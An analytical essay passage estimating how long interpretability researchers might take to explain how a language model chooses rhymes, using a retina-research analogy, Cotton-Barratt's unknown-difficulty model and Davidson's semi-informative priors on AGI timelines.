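Explaining direction selectivity in the retina took about 50 years, from the early 1960s to the wiring-based model of 2014. That work uncovered the mechanism of one behaviour, so a comparable goal for interpretability might be a full account of how a language model chooses its rhymes.

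Nobody has counted the people who worked on the retina, so suppose that 50 worked on it at any one time and that ten work on the rhymes.

For throughput, a laboratory can activate about 32,000 worm neurons a year, and one chip can make about two billion patches in a large language model. The ratio is about 60,000. Research code often runs slowly and many prompts are near-copies of each other, so 10,000 is a safer figure. The calculation then goes as follows:

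1. The interpretability team has a fifth of the people. With an exponent of 0.5, that lengthens the work by 5^0.5, or about 2.2 times.
2. It has 10,000 times the throughput. With an elasticity of 0.25, that shortens the work by 10,000^0.25, or ten times.
3. Assume for now that the two problems are equally hard.
4. The result is 50 × 2.2 ÷ 10 × 1, or about 11 years.

The ten people would put in about 110 researcher-years, compared with 2,500 for the biologists. The tenfold gain from throughput is well inside the 2- to 30-fold range estimated earlier for a single mechanism.

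The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Less favourable value | Result | More favourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological time | 60 years | 13 years | 40 years | 9 years |
| Interpretability researchers | 2 | 25 years | 50 | 5 years |
| Parallel-research exponent | 0.8 | 18 years | 0.2 | 7 years |
| Throughput advantage | 1,000-fold | 20 years | 100,000-fold | 6 years |
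| Throughput elasticity | 0.05 | 71 years | 0.3 | 7 years |
| Relative difficulty | 10 | 112 years | 0.1 | 1 year |

Apart from relative difficulty, the elasticity matters most. An elasticity of 0.1 shortens the work by a factor of only about 2.5, to 45 years, which is not much less than the biologists took. An elasticity of 0.5 shortens it by a factor of 100, to 13 months, but is more plausible for a parts list than for a mechanism. Below about 0.09, the cheap experiments don't make up for the smaller team.

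The elasticity has this much influence because it is the exponent on a very large number, 10,000. Raising it by 0.1 changes the answer by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5. Raising the parallel-research exponent by 0.1 changes the answer by a factor of only 5^0.1, or about 1.17.

Errors can also combine. The answer is over 150 years if biological time, the exponent, the throughput advantage and the elasticity all take their less favourable values, and under two years if they all take their more favourable ones. Both figures still assume that the problems are equally hard.

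### The constant-rate assumption

The formula treats each project as if the same number of people worked at the same speed throughout, but this isn't true of either side of the retina comparison.

The figure of 32,000 activations a year comes from modern equipment, which nobody had in the 1960s. If throughput in the retina work doubled every seven years, as Stevenson and Kording found for the number of neurons recorded at once, it would have risen about 140-fold in 50 years. With an elasticity of 0.25, the 50 years of work would have taken about 29 years at the final speed, and the converted time would fall from 11 years to a little over six.

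The interpretability team may also grow. If it grew by 21 per cent a year, the extrapolated rate for the whole field, it would do six years of work in about five. So allowing for change on both sides more than halves the original answer.

Serial steps, by contrast, make the work take longer than the formula estimates, because the formula has no minimum duration. Its very short estimates, including the 13 months above, are therefore the least trustworthy.

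### Why biology cannot supply the relative difficulty

Even if we could perfectly isolate the part of the retina's 50 years that was due to difficulty, we would learn only about retinas. To judge relative difficulty, we also need evidence from interpretability.

We could calculate the relative difficulty from a finished interpretability project with the same endpoint, by dividing the time it took by the time the formula gives for equal difficulty. If the ten people explained the rhymes in two years and the formula gives 11, the relative difficulty is 0.18. But if the elasticity is really 0.1, the formula gives 45 years and the relative difficulty is 0.04. So we can't tell from one finished project whether the network was easy, or whether it was hard and cheap experiments helped a great deal.

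Researchers could separate the effect of throughput from that of difficulty by giving several teams the same trained network and limiting how many interventions some of them may run. The difficulty would be the same for every team, so any consistent difference in speed would come from throughput. This would directly measure the elasticity of speed with respect to throughput, which no biological case has done.

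Arguments about difficulty also tend to count the same advantage twice. Most of the items on Olah's list, such as recording every neuron or silencing any of them, make experiments faster, so the throughput bracket already includes them. Relative difficulty should include only differences between the systems themselves. Two examples point in opposite directions, and nobody knows how to quantify either. Worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that act outside the synapses, whereas every influence in an artificial network passes through arithmetic that researchers can look up. This suggests a relative difficulty below 1 for networks. But biologists studying one animal can borrow knowledge from its relatives, and interpretability researchers have much less to borrow, which suggests a higher value.

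### Forecasting from failure alone

Another approach needs no biological case. It uses the amount of effort that has already failed to estimate how likely the next stretch of effort is to succeed. Owen Cotton-Barratt described a simple version in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. It is meant for one-off problems, such as fusion power or an unproved conjecture, where we don't know even roughly how much work is needed.

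In the model, a problem is completely unsolved until total effort reaches a threshold, and completely solved after that. We don't know where the threshold is, so we choose a lowest and a highest plausible value and spread our belief evenly between them on a logarithmic scale (a *log-uniform* distribution). The threshold is then as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 200,000, because both ranges are doublings.

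If the effort so far has failed, the threshold can't lie below it. We discard that part of the range and rescale the rest, which gives:

chance of success = ln(new total ÷ total so far) ÷ ln(upper limit ÷ total so far)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The lowest plausible value has dropped out, so we no longer need to know it.

Suppose 500 researcher-years have gone into interpretability without reaching some goal, and that the goal might need as many as 1,000,000. That upper limit equals about 67 years of neuroscience at the 15,000 researcher-years a year estimated earlier. The chance that the next 500 researcher-years reach the goal is ln 2 ÷ ln 2,000, or about 9 per cent. The effort spent so far is uncertain, and the chance would be 10 per cent if it were 400 researcher-years and 6 per cent if it were 1,000. At the field's estimated size and growth, the next 500 researcher-years would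 take between 1.3 and 2.4 years.

A forecaster with a single best guess would give a much more extreme answer, expecting certain success if the guess were 800 researcher-years and certain failure if it were 5,000. finm (2024) argues in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* that the less we know about how much effort a problem needs, the less likely our own extra effort is to make the difference.

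The upper limit is a guess, but the chance for the next 500 researcher-years doesn't depend on it very strongly:

| Upper limit (researcher-years) | Chance that the next 500 succeed | Total effort needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 7,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 22,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 7% | 71,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5% | 710,000 |

Raising the limit from a million to a billion only about halves the chance. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt writes that the logarithm makes it hard for this guess to change the value of research by more than about a factor of ten. He gives nuclear fusion as an example. With $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current total, another dollar of research is worth about $22. If the even chance came only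 at 10,000 times the current total, the dollar would still be worth about $11.

That is reassuring for someone deciding whether to fund research, but it doesn't help much with timescales, because the last column of the table rises with the square root of the limit. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a billion increases the effort needed for an even chance more than 300-fold.

The model also gives a constant yearly chance of a solution if total effort grows at a steady rate. At 21 per cent a year, the total would rise from 500 to a million researcher-years in about 40 years, with the same 2.5 per cent chance of a solution each year. But the field would need roughly 170,000 people by the end, several times the membership of the Society for Neuroscience. Growth would almost certainly slow before then, and the yearly chance would fall with it.

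### Objections to the log-uniform model

**The shape of the distribution is a choice.** The Global Priorities Project essay also discusses a Pareto distribution, which replaces the upper limit with a "shape parameter" that controls how likely very large difficulties are. With a shape parameter of 1, the next 500 researcher-years have a 50 per cent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 9 per cent requires a shape parameter of about 0.13. Cotton-Barratt thinks people will find it easier to guess a sensible upper limit than a sensible shape parameter. That seems right, but it supports using an upper limit only on grounds of convenience.

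**The problem may have no solution.** Cotton-Barratt's model assumes that the task is possible. He agreed with this when a reader asked how long he would expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked, and he suggested multiplying the result by the probability that the task is possible. If we think there is an 80 per cent chance that anyone can predict a whole network from an explanation, the 9 per cent falls to about 7 per cent.

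**We usually know more about a problem than that past work has failed to solve it.** Nobody thinks another $100 will solve fusion today, because researchers can see that they aren't close to a solution. If a goal requires a known amount of routine work, the threshold can't be lower than that amount. If a slow method would certainly succeed, a large share of the probability belongs at the cost of that method. Cotton-Barratt accepts all of these as cases where the model fails. Elsewhere he calls it "badly wrong" for problems that are necessarily hard and not solvable soon, such as sending people to other stars. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* makes a similar exception for problems with no feasible plan of attack. Critics of interpretability could argue that whole-system prediction is one of these.

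**Progress is often partial.** Another reader doubted that technical progress is all or nothing, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that it often isn't. Interpretability researchers have explained some behaviours and not others, so the model has to be applied to a goal with a clear endpoint, such as one problem on Sharkey and colleagues' list. Even then, solving most parts of the problem may be little progress, since one part can contain nearly all the difficulty.

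**The forecast depends on what we count as effort, because units of effort are not all equal.** Chen and colleagues' AI agents cost about $4 an hour, so a million agent-hours, the number of hours in 500 researcher-years, would cost $4 million, excluding chips. If every agent-hour counted as a human hour, a fairly small grant would buy a 9 per cent chance of reaching the goal. That is hard to believe for a goal that depends on human judgement.

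### What changing the units did to a forecast

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, shows how much the choice of units can matter. Davidson estimated the probability that somebody would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much effort people had put into AI research and that AGI didn't exist yet.

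He treated the effort as a series of *trials*, each with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule, the simplest for this situation, gives a 20 per cent chance of success by 2036. But Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50 per cent chance in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years.

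Davidson therefore chose a lower starting chance, 1 in 300 for the first year, after looking at other ambitious technologies. Each failed year adds one to the 300. After 64 failures the chance for the next year was 1 in 364, and the chance over the 16 years to 2036 works out as follows:

chance = coming trials ÷ (299 + past trials + coming trials) = 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

He then changed the definition of a trial from a calendar year to either a 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI or a 1 per cent increase in the largest amount of computing power (*compute*) anyone had used to develop a system.

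| One trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1 per cent more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1 per cent more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The new units raised the central estimate two- to fourfold. These percentages were deliberately calculated without accounting for what AI systems could already do, and they rely on spending assumptions from 2021. The difference between the rows is what matters for interpretability.

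For researcher-years, the reason is that AI was growing unusually fast. Davidson set the starting chance so that both units would give the same answer for a field growing at 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI publications had grown by about 11 per cent a year, so each calendar year contains as many 1 per cent increases as 2.5 years in the average field. The 64 past years then count as about 159 trials and the 16 coming years as about 40, so the chance is 40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent.

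Counting more past trials also means counting more failures, which lowers the estimate. But someone who expected only a 1 in 300 chance per trial learns little from 159 failures. For someone who started at 1 in 50, the failures would matter more, so the same change of units would raise the estimate only from 12 to 16 per cent.

The compute estimate depends on spending, and Davidson considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for the largest system. He expected computing to become another 100 times cheaper by 2036. His central assumptions gave 7 per cent for the smaller budget and 13 per cent for the larger, or about 10 on average. He reached 15 mostly by giving half the weight to a much later start date, when computers first had roughly the power needed to run and test a brain-like system. The later start removes most of the failures from the record. Changing the unit therefore raised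 the estimate only about two and a half times, and the later start date accounts for most of the rest of the fourfold rise.

The same change would have a larger effect on interpretability, which has grown faster than AI research did. If the field doubles its cumulative total in two years, it goes through about 70 increases of 1 per cent. A field growing at 4.3 per cent a year would go through eight or nine in the same two years.

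Davidson counted percentage increases in total research because of problems with counting researcher-years. If each researcher-year were an equal trial, the forecast for a growing field would concentrate around one date, such as 50 years after the start, with much less chance at 30 or 70. The forecast chance of success in the following year would also be just as high after a million years of failure. He admits that his preferred unit ignores the benefit of spreading research over time. A crash programme that doubles the total in one year counts the same as a field that doubles it in twenty, even if some of the work has to happen in order.

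### Is research a series of equal trials?

The usual objection is that inventors don't have the same chance of success every year. Nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric light bulb, however many people had tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the late nineteenth century, success was likely. A model that gives the first attempt the same chance as the thousandth leaves out the knowledge gained in between. At most, such a model describes the last stage, which resembled a series of trials because Edison's laboratory tested one filament material after another.

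Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic and offers three replies. The first is to start counting later, after the early years when success was hopeless. The second is to model AGI as several separate achievements, all of them required. The third is to ignore the description in terms of trials and look only at the resulting forecast, which he argues would change by less than a factor of two under other reasonable models.

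The second reply works only if we don't know that several independent steps remain. In Open Philanthropy's report, the models with several steps give a very low chance at first, but after 20 to 50 years they agree with the simple model to within a factor of two, because they don't specify how many steps remain and there may be just one left. If we know that several remain, the chance under Laplace's rule drops from the 20 per cent mentioned above for one missing achievement to 4 per cent for two and 0.8 per cent for three.

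This makes the objection stronger for interpretability than for AI as a whole. Counted from 2015, the field is about eleven years old, which is still young enough for a model without steps to overestimate the chance of success. The field looks much older if its age is measured in 1 per cent increases, because it has grown from a handful of researcher-years to several hundred, and an average field would take more than a century to grow that much. Calendar age is the better guide here, because researchers couldn't work on circuits until they had the idea of a feature, and the field's growth from almost nothing didn't remove that wait. A 9 per cent chance over the next 500 researcher-years is therefore probably too high for a goal that still needs several new ideas.
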